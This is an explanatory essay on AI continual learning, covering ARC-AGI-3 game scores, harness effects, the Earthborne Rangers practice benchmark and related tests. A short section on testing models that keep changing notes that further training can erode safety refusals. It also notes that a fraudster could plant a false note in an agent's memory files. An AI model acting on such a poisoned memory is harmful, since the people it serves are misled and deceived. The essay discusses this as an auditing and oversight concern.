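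This is good evidence that a model can learn a workplace's software by changing its weights, without a teacher. But the agent practised on copies of programs that the researchers could create and delete in batches. A firm can't let an agent practise paying its real suppliers. The judge also agreed with people only 93% of the time, so the agent may sometimes have been rewarded for the wrong thing.

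### Frozen weights and a folder of files

A December 2026 entry to the ARC Prize shows how much an agent can learn without such training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the agent, which uses an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. When the agent met an unfamiliar *ARC-AGI-3* game, it formed a hypothesis about the rules and tested it with a few actions. It then recorded in its files which rules it had confirmed or ruled out, along with any scripts worth reusing. The agent kept these files when its context filled up and it had to start a new one. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, and none of its weights changed in response to the test games.

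The result refutes the strong claim that a system with fixed weights can't learn the rules of an environment nobody prepared it for. The agent didn't know the rules beforehand, and what it learned was stored in its context and files.

Training may also have contributed to the performance. One of Frieder's selected submissions in each track used weights that he had improved by reinforcement learning before the test, and in *ARC-AGI-3* the system switched to those weights after six hours. Frieder attributes the performance to many design and training choices together. Training made the model a better player in general, while the files stored what it found out about a particular game.

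The games also suit written notes, because their rules are few and exact enough for an agent to state in a sentence or a short program. The whole run lasted nine hours, while Byrnes's linear algebra student and Patel's saxophonist need weeks or years to learn. A game like chess, in which a player can know all the rules and still be a beginner, would be a harder test for a system with fixed weights.

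### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers usually train a system, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. *Position* (2026) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning while in use. But a major advantage of freezing is that people use the same model that passed the tests.

Further training can undo safe behaviour even when nobody intends it to. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a set of tests in which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened its general abilities, its ability to follow instructions and its safety training. This is ordinary catastrophic forgetting. Just as the two-weight model lost half of what it had learned about large invoices when it was trained on small ones, a language model may stop refusing dangerous requests when it is trained to fill in forms.

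Frequent updates make testing much harder. A model that changes every five hours, as Cursor's has done, goes through about 1,750 versions a year. If a thorough safety test takes two weeks, the tested model is 67 versions out of date by the time the test ends. Suppose each update independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking some safeguard without anyone noticing. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is then about 83%. If every customer has a separate adapter, each customer's model also needs testing.

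Developers can reduce the risk by running quick tests before each update, mixing safety examples into the training, limiting which weights may change, and keeping old versions to restore. But quick tests find only the problems somebody thought to test for, and restoring an old version discards anything useful the model has learned since.

An agent that learns by writing notes, without changing its weights, may still behave differently from the version that passed the tests. It might have written "the manager always approves these" in its files, or a fraudster might have got a false note into them. But an auditor can read the note, find out when it was written and delete that one line, which nobody can yet do with a lesson spread across billions of weights.

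## How well AI systems handle environments they have never seen

If broad training works as well as Dario Amodei expects, a model should do well on its first attempt in an unfamiliar environment. *ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with a set of small games that come without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026, but by November one had scored 100%. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise is due to the models and how much to the software around them.

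### A maze without instructions

In one of the public games, ls20, the player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys, which move a small block around a maze. One pattern appears in the corner of the screen and another on a door. When the block steps on a certain square, the pattern in the corner rotates. Once the two patterns match, the block can enter the door and finish the level. A bar gets shorter with every move, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out. Nobody tells the player any of this. Even the game's name is meaningless, because the designers keep the descriptive names secret to avoid giving away the rules.

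The Foundation wanted to test four abilities, and the game ls20 requires all of them. The player has to explore, for instance by stepping on an odd-looking square to see what happens. She has to model the game, which includes working out that each visit to the square turns the pattern once. She has to set a goal, since the only hint that she should match the two patterns is the patterns themselves. And she has to plan a route that visits the square often enough and still reaches the door in time.

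The first level of each game is deliberately easy. Someone pressing keys at random would win the first level of one game, ls20, one time in 355. The designers checked that a million random steps would not get a player through the later levels.

The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

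Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation tests companies' models on another 55 semi-private games and keeps 55 more fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should be of limited help.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, and an ordinary person might well fail several.

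### Scoring a level

The score for a level depends on how few actions the player needs:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the player's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median for people who finished the level on their first visit to the game. A player who uses fewer than *h* actions gets a small, capped bonus.

Suppose *h* is 20. A system that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. At 100 actions the score is 4%, and the Foundation stops the attempt because it allows only five times the human number of actions. Restarting a level counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Thinking time isn't counted, so a system can reason for an hour before each move without losing points.

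Squaring the ratio makes blind searching almost worthless. In a 2025 preview of the test, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The two best entries in that preview's competition tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance.

Later levels count for more. In a game of six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. A system that finishes only the first level, and does so as efficiently as a person, gets 1/21, or 4.8%, for the game. One that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person on each gets 25%. The score is therefore not the share of games a system can solve. People don't usually score 100% either; OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

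### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. If all the games had six levels, a system could score 0.5% by efficiently finishing the easiest level in about one game out of ten and nothing else.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. The Foundation studied 160 of their runs and attributed the failures to three systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and solved five games that no earlier model had solved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

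OpenAI then offered another explanation for its own models' low scores. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time it moved. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per square, 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 pictures of the grid.

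OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 earned its score on the harder hidden games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

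In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning in much the way OpenAI had recommended. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

Many reports compare the 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage did too, and that the two scores came from different harnesses. Even within the standard harness, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

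By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the Foundation's results (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the 100% but not the two standard-harness scores, because it lists only one score per model, apparently the best.

| Released (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
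|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many other models still do badly. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5% on the original ARC puzzles and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, but only 5.8% on the games. Meta's Muse Spark Open scores 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.4% on the same three tests. How well a model works out a rule from a few finished examples is evidently a poor guide to whether it can find out the rules by acting.

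Results for smaller systems look different in the Foundation's annual competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware and winners must publish their solutions. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, while the track's $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Frieder's agent reached a similar level on the public leaderboard. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams passed 85%, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. But these teams built their systems for the test, so their scores are weaker evidence of how AI handles environments that nobody prepared it for.

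### Keeping one's train of thought

The standard harness tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it will see its whole reply again on the next turn. The model can leave itself notes in the reply but loses any reasoning it doesn't write there. The provider adapter saves the reasoning between turns in a form outsiders can't read, and it compacts long conversations.

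Astra's score in the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and, according to The Next Web, 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. The last result is puzzling if the adapter helps mainly by saving private reasoning, since there should have been little to save. Keeping a fuller record of the game, including whatever the model wrote openly, may matter at least as much.

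People who regard the adapter as outside help can cite the results of harnesses from earlier in the year. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The designers had apparently built some of their own understanding into the harness, and it helped only where that understanding applied. The Foundation concluded that official scores should come from models without such help, because a future AGI wouldn't need it.

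By August, outside teams had reported near-perfect scores with good models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If the first model scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game with the second and kept the better result, which somewhat inflated the total. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for an agent system built around Opus 5, against 30% for the model alone.

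But the adapter provides a kind of memory that developers also use in ordinary products, rather than tips for playing games. Chollet accepted this distinction in July, when, according to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format but allowed general settings "available to all API users", meaning anyone who pays to run the model through the developer's software. He admitted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the Foundation reported the settings and costs clearly.

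The human testers couldn't use tools, but they also had the equivalent of an adapter, because they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A tester who lost her train of thought after every key press and had only a note to go on would surely have scored much lower. The standard harness therefore puts models at a disadvantage that none of the human testers had.

The standard scores still reveal a weakness in deciding what to remember. GPT-6.2 Astra can score nearly 30 points higher when it doesn't have to choose what to write down. Fable 5.2 leads when each model relies on its notes, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapters. For a job that lasts months, the ability to take good notes may matter more, because no context will hold all of the system's reasoning.

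The adapter score better measures whether an AI system can master an unfamiliar game, since the memory is general and people have it too. It is also good evidence for the view that a fixed model with memory is enough. However, each game takes a person only a few minutes, and these scores don't measure whether a system carries anything from one game to the next or gets better over weeks.

### Rules in a private shorthand

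ARC Prize found that Astra built compact symbolic models of unfamiliar games. Astra wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

A model of this kind for ls20 might need only three rules. Stepping on the special square turns the pattern once, the door opens if the patterns match, and each move uses one unit of the bar. Suppose the pattern needs three turns, the square is 6 moves away, and the door is 9 moves beyond it. Stepping off the square and back on takes 2 moves, and the player has to do this twice. The route takes 6 + 2 + 2 + 9 = 19 moves, so a bar of 20 is just long enough. The player can work this out before moving, and if the pattern turns the wrong way on the first visit, she knows at once which rule to correct.

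A system can use fewer actions than people partly because it can try out many routes in its reasoning and carry out only the best one. A patient person could do the same, but most people playing a puzzle game would rather press a key and see what happens.

Opus 5 had shown something similar in July. The Decoder reports that the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. For example, if a mirror runs down column 32, an object in column *x* is reflected in column 64 − *x*, so one equation replaces a long list of observations.

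Zeng and colleagues had built a harness to make models work this way. The model first decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Astra apparently arrived at a similar method without a harness that required it. The Foundation had predicted in March that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models. This had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and became part of how OpenAI's o1 worked.

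The behaviour also bears on the claim by Roli and colleagues that an algorithm can only work with categories somebody has fixed for it. The games' designers fixed the squares and the 16 colours, but nobody specified which squares formed an object or what the objects did, so Astra had to find useful categories itself. It is less clear how much the shorthand contributed to its score. Measuring this would require comparing Astra with a version that played as many games without writing any rules down.

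### Thousands of similar games

Chollet and his colleagues at the Foundation worry that a developer could train a model on so many similar tasks that the hidden test tasks are no longer new to it. The developer can have the model generate tasks, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of rounds, the model may have little left to work out at test time.

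They believe this happened with the older puzzles, intentionally or not. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained no mention of the test or of which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's reasoning used 3 for green and 6 for magenta, as the puzzles do.

Specialised systems have also done surprisingly well on the puzzles. Faisal mentions a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Neither system could do an unrelated task such as sorting out a supplier's invoice.

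Training on the 25 public games alone probably couldn't explain the success on *ARC-AGI-3*, because the hidden games use mostly different mechanics, but training on thousands of newly invented games might. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within ten weeks of one another, after none had passed 31% in July. This could have happened because models became much better at reasoning in general, or because all three companies started training on similar games when the test came out.

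Success at quite different games would help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is better evidence than its success at Pokémon FireRed, an old game that people have written a great deal about. But Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, and the model could have read about the original.

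Lance Ying and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI should be tested on games whose underlying structure is new, and that the tests should keep introducing new structures. The results of 2026 strengthen their case. Once a test becomes famous, its format is no longer new, even if its designers keep every game secret.

#### Seeing the grid

The first scores may also have understated how well models could reason. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of five public *ARC-AGI-3* games but use short strings of text instead of a grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the hidden *ARC-AGI-3* games, cleared every level of all five text versions without knowing the rules.

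The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are essentially about space. The public games are also easier than the hidden ones. The Foundation denies that reading the grid held models back, since Opus 4.6 got 97.1% on one game from the same kind of input once it had the right harness. Still, a model that spends much of its effort finding the objects in 4,096 numbers has less left for working out what those objects do. Part of the rise from under 1% to 100% may therefore come from better grid reading and memory, and the low scores in March weren't good evidence that the models couldn't discover rules.

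#### Fixed rules and hidden costs

ARC Prize's games are closed environments, even when they are new to the player. Each game has fixed rules and a fixed winning condition, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and nothing happens until the player moves. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Scores on these games can't show how a system would cope when an office replaces its software or a manager changes her mind.

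Action efficiency also leaves out the cost of thinking. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 hidden games. Human testers were paid $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game at most. Astra used fewer moves than most people but cost roughly 17 times as much per game. The higher cost is a fair objection to calling Astra as efficient as a person, but not to the claim that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

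Some of the doubts from March are now out of date. The Foundation wrote then that AI systems struggled to play consistently "without significant external scaffolding", but Fable 5.2 has since scored 81.2% in the standard harness. The average tester scored an estimated 48%, though on different games. ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

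### The invention gap

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require a system to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

The organisers attribute the mathematical results of 2026 to the abilities that *ARC-AGI-3* tests, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. They think AI can now work exhaustively through an open problem once somebody has stated it formally, and they intend the new test to go beyond that.

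A test of invention will be hard to score. *ARC-AGI-3* can count actions because every level has a defined winning state. If a test of invention also has an answer that a program can check, sceptics can say that the system only searched for it, as they do about the proofs. If it has no such answer, people have to judge whether an idea is new and good, and they disagree about that.

Calibrating such a test on people would be hard too. Members of the public could solve the Foundation's games in about eight minutes, but few people can produce an important new idea in an afternoon. If ARC-AGI-4 keeps the rule that ordinary people must be able to pass, it will probably have to measure small inventions, like the one the robot made in Cup World.

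## Whether AI systems improve with practice

In July 2026, leading AI models could play a board game 30 times, taking notes as they went, without getting better at it. By the end of the year, three newer models improved over ten playthroughs almost as much as people did. Older models had already shown some learning on other tests, mainly because those tests involved easier things to learn or gave more feedback.

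### Better starts and gains from practice

An AI system may do better at a task this year than last because its developer released a model that is better from the first attempt, or because the system learned from earlier attempts. Only the second is continual learning. To separate the two, researchers measure gain, the part of a score that is due to earlier experience with related tasks.

Suppose a system does four tasks in a row for one firm and keeps its notes throughout. Researchers then rerun it on the same tasks, but wipe its memory before each one.

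| Task | Score with memory | Score without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

The system's score with memory fell between the second task and the third because the third task was harder, even though the notes helped more than before. The average gain from memory is 15 points. A stronger system that scored 80 on every task, with or without memory, would be more useful to the firm but would have a gain of zero.

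Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also adjust for how much room a system has to improve:

normalized gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

In the example, gain is (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.25, so memory took the system a quarter of the way from its usual score to a perfect one. Gain can be negative if a system's notes mislead it.

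Models' starting ability can rise quickly, as it has in the deck-building strategy video game Slay the Spire. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) introduces SpireClimb, a test in which models play the game on a computer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

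The game is nearly ten years old, so models have been trained on a lot of text about it. The researchers therefore tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. This suggests that Astra wasn't relying only on what it had learned from text about the first game. But a win rate doesn't show whether a model played its fiftieth run any better than its first, and a model that retained nothing between runs could have achieved the same results.

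### Thirty playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers*

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the progress of AI, built a test of whether models improve with practice, using *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision is not much of a handicap. The test covers the first five days of a 20- to 25-day campaign. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play those five days.

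A model plays the same five days repeatedly. It gets the rules, a map and a way to look up cards, but it has to discover which achievements count towards the maximum score of 21. The model is told that only the last fifth of the playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment. Its context fills up several times in each playthrough, and the harness then compacts it, which can lose details the model hasn't written down.

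Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results, for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert had reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than the previous year's GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started with higher scores.

Their worst weakness was in handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out, so every card lost is also lost time. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue a round, and random play took 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1. Players start with a deck of 24 cards, and the figures fit a deck that also loses one card a round in ordinary play:

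- expert: 24 / (1 + 0.6) = 15 rounds a day
- GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8: 24 / (1 + 2.1) = 7.7 rounds
- random play: 24 / (1 + 3.5) = 5.3 rounds

The models therefore had about half as much time as the expert to pursue objectives. They tended to chase an objective while a hostile creature was still harassing them, whereas the expert would have dealt with the creature first. Thirty playthroughs should be plenty to learn to deal with the creature first.

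The models also experimented very little. The choices a player makes before a playthrough give 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. A model could have tried most of the types in its 24 practice playthroughs, but each model used a single type for at least half of them, and in the most extreme case for all of them. Newer models didn't experiment more. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to get to the ones that counted.

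#### An expert's notes

Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. If bad notes had been the models' only problem, the guide should have fixed it. The guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, which Epoch AI considered a modest gain given that it essentially contained the answers.

That conclusion changed after Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommended a particular deck and set out the steps to follow. The new guide helped more, so the models could use good, specific notes better than the first experiment suggested. They were still bad at writing such notes themselves.

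Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits AI tests, to review the benchmark in July. The auditors praised the game but thought the set-up made it hard for models to show what they could learn. Agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether a model will organise its notes without being told to.

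That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it limits what the July result can show, because a firm that deployed an agent could easily add an instruction to tidy its notes every evening. Small differences between scores also mean little, since a model's score could change by one to three objectives depending on how full the context gets before compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when its harness compacted earlier.

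### One overpowered card

The expert score in the July report came from one experienced player's recollection of a recent playthrough. For a better comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Their experience with the game varied, and they used the same text-based version as the models, with a slightly more user-friendly display. Participants earned a 25% bonus for scoring 10 or more, which the researchers labelled "better than AI", and a 50% bonus for scoring 15 or more. Two people dropped out. The highest score was a perfect 21.

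GPT-6 Astra then matched that score on more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarises the researcher's October report. Astra had found a card that let it avoid much of the trouble with fatigue and travel. The best human player had also exploited this card, and earlier models had used it without recognising how powerful it was.

In September, Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". It didn't regard the strategy as cheating. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card, so the ban probably doesn't make older scores misleading.

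An employer might see this differently, since a clerk who finds a legitimate way to do a day's work in an hour has learned something valuable. But a perfect final score doesn't show when Astra found the trick. It may have started strong by spotting the card while reading the rules, or it may have learned from practice by discovering the card's power in play and using it in later playthroughs. Only a comparison with a run that allowed no practice could show which happened.

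Epoch AI measures improvement with practice by giving a model only two playthroughs and telling it to score as high as possible right away. It subtracts the better of those two scores from the better of the last two in a longer run. At the time of the audit, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two in one of the settings Epoch AI tried, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

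### Almost as much as people

The newest results are better still. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This seems somewhat inconsistent with the five objectives that Opus 5.5 had already gained. Perhaps Opus improved that much only in the one setting, which may have allowed the banned card or let it hand playthroughs to other agents. Within about five months, models had gone from no measurable gain to nearly as large a gain as humans make.

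The comparison with people isn't exact. Researchers can't reset a person's memory after two playthroughs, so Epoch AI compares the better of a person's first two scores with the better of the last two that count. People knew their early scores didn't matter, and if they spent those playthroughs exploring, their later improvement would seem larger than it was. The researchers read the records and saw no sign of this, but any such effect would mean the models were even closer to people than the figures suggest. The larger worry is that 13 people from the creators' own circles are a small and unusual sample.

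Developers might also have trained the newer models on similar games, as Chollet and his colleagues suspect they did with ARC puzzles. Epoch AI thought in July that focused training would probably help. But gain is harder to inflate this way than an ordinary score. A model that had already mastered *Earthborne Rangers* in training would do well in its first two playthroughs and have little left to learn, so its gain would be small. Training a model on many different games, and letting it keep notes, could produce a real improvement in gain by teaching it how to practise.

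The result supports those who think a fixed model with memory is enough, because the models improved through notes and summaries without changing their weights. They couldn't have relied on rereading everything, since their contexts filled up several times in every playthrough. The result also weakens Patel's saxophone story a little. Playing the game well takes judgement as well as facts, and the models evidently passed some of that judgement on in writing. But judgement about when to fight a creature is much easier to put into words than breath control.

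Ten playthroughs is also a small number. Epoch AI used to run some models for 18 playthroughs, but stopped in September because the extra practice had little effect for its cost. Fable 5.2 came out in November, after the longer runs had ended. It might keep improving where older models levelled off, or its notes might stop helping after the tenth playthrough.

### A database with misleading names

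*Earthborne Rangers* is one game, and a model might be unusually good or bad at learning it. Asawa and colleagues tried to cover a wider range of work with Continual Learning Bench, which has six sequences of related tasks, 301 in all. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience with earlier ones would help with later ones.

| Sequence | Tasks | What a system can learn along the way |
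|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in one program | 19 | how the code fits together |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | the habits of particular transmitters |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | how different studies record the same facts |
| Answering questions from a database | 40 | what its tables and columns mean |
| Poker against a fixed opponent | 120 | the opponent's weaknesses |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | how each shop's sales grow |

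The database contains product reviews under unhelpful names. A column called "vrf", for example, shows whether a purchase was verified. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, so 1999 means $19.99 for a pair of headphones but $1,999 for a sofa. An agent may make 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its score is the share it doesn't use. An agent that needs 12 queries for the first question scores 0.2. If it remembers what it learned and needs only three for a later question, it scores 0.8. Halfway through, the database changes its table names and some of its formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

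Asawa and colleagues tested several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole record of earlier tasks in the context. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes and sees them at each step. A program called Mem0 extracts memories automatically and fetches the ten most relevant, and another called ACE updates a playbook after every task. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the test, publishes the results. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT-5.4 did as follows with each kind of memory:

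| Memory | Score | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record in context | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18 |
| Mem0 | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18 |
| Notepad | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14 |
| ACE | 0.066 | 0.077 | $63 |

A score of 0 matches GPT-5.4 with no memory, and 1 is perfect. Keeping the whole record gave the best score, and the most expensive memory gave the worst. Mem0 had a larger gain than the plain record despite its lower score, presumably because the system built around it started out worse. The highest score overall was 0.196, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record in its context. Its gain was 0.241, so with experience it closed about a quarter of the gap between its unaided score and the maximum.

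The plain record probably did well because it kept details that the notes left out. That advantage may not last in a longer job, since a model's context may hold twelve sales forecasts but probably not a year of them.

The agents often held on to a wrong belief from early in a sequence after feedback had shown it was wrong. They also made the opposite mistake of relying too much on the latest tasks and too little on older ones that were still relevant. Agents with fixed weights evidently face the same trade-off between keeping old knowledge and taking in new as networks that change their weights. For example, an agent has to decide whether an old note about prices is out of date or applies to a part of the database it hasn't visited recently.

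These results are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026. The newest models in the ranking, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, are older than all the models that improved substantially at *Earthborne Rangers*. A person might also forget what "vrf" means by the fortieth question, and Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so it isn't clear whether a gain of 0.241 is poor or fairly good.

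### Twelve hours on one problem

In the same month that Epoch AI found no improvement, researchers at ByteDance Seed reported that models learned steadily from experience. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematics, office work and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit attempts throughout, getting back scores, error messages and hints. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded their time.

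In one gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 247 scored attempts. ByteDance Seed says that large improvements in such runs often came when an agent redefined the problem or broke it into parts, and that small adjustments contributed less.

In individual runs, some agents improved steadily, some quickly reached a plateau, and some made no progress for hours before a breakthrough. The last pattern was even sharper in ARC Prize's games, where ARC Prize found that leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they had worked out a game's mechanics. But when ByteDance Seed averaged each model's 402 runs, the average followed a smooth "log-sigmoid" curve, which explained 99.8% of its variation over time.

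Such a curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time. In a common form, the score after *t* hours is

*S*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + (*h* / *t*)^*k*)

where *M* is the highest score the agent would ever reach, *h* is the time it needs to get halfway there, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. With *M* = 80, *h* = 2 and *k* = 1, the score is 27 after one hour, 40 after two, 53 after four, 64 after eight and 71 after sixteen. The agent keeps improving, but each further improvement takes much longer. The smoothness of the average doesn't make one run predictable, just as a life table can't tell a person when she will die.

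A rising score isn't always a sign of learning. Suppose a program submits random answers whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and researchers record its best score so far. That best score averages 50 after one attempt, 80 after four and 90 after nine, although the ninth attempt is, on average, no better than the first. GPT-5.5 was doing more than this if it was reorganising the problem in response to feedback. But researchers have to examine how an agent made its later attempts, or test it on a related problem, to tell learning from persistence.

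Pareto's *Introducing LeapBench* scores models by the area under the curve of their best result so far, which rewards early improvement as well as a good final result. Using this score instead of the final result changed the top-ranked model on 53% of 45 biology tasks. On many of those tasks, the two top-ranked models finished within 1% of each other, but the faster one typically reached its best result in 7 rounds and the other in 15. That is a large saving when each round is a laboratory experiment. Pareto sells services to AI developers and designed the test itself, so independent replication would make the result more convincing.

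ByteDance Seed also found that newer models learned faster. It chose 18 tasks on which successive models began at a similar level, so that a better start would not be mistaken for learning, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. Among models released between September 2025 and May 2026, learning speed nearly doubled every three months. At that rate, the newest model would have learned about six times as fast as the oldest.

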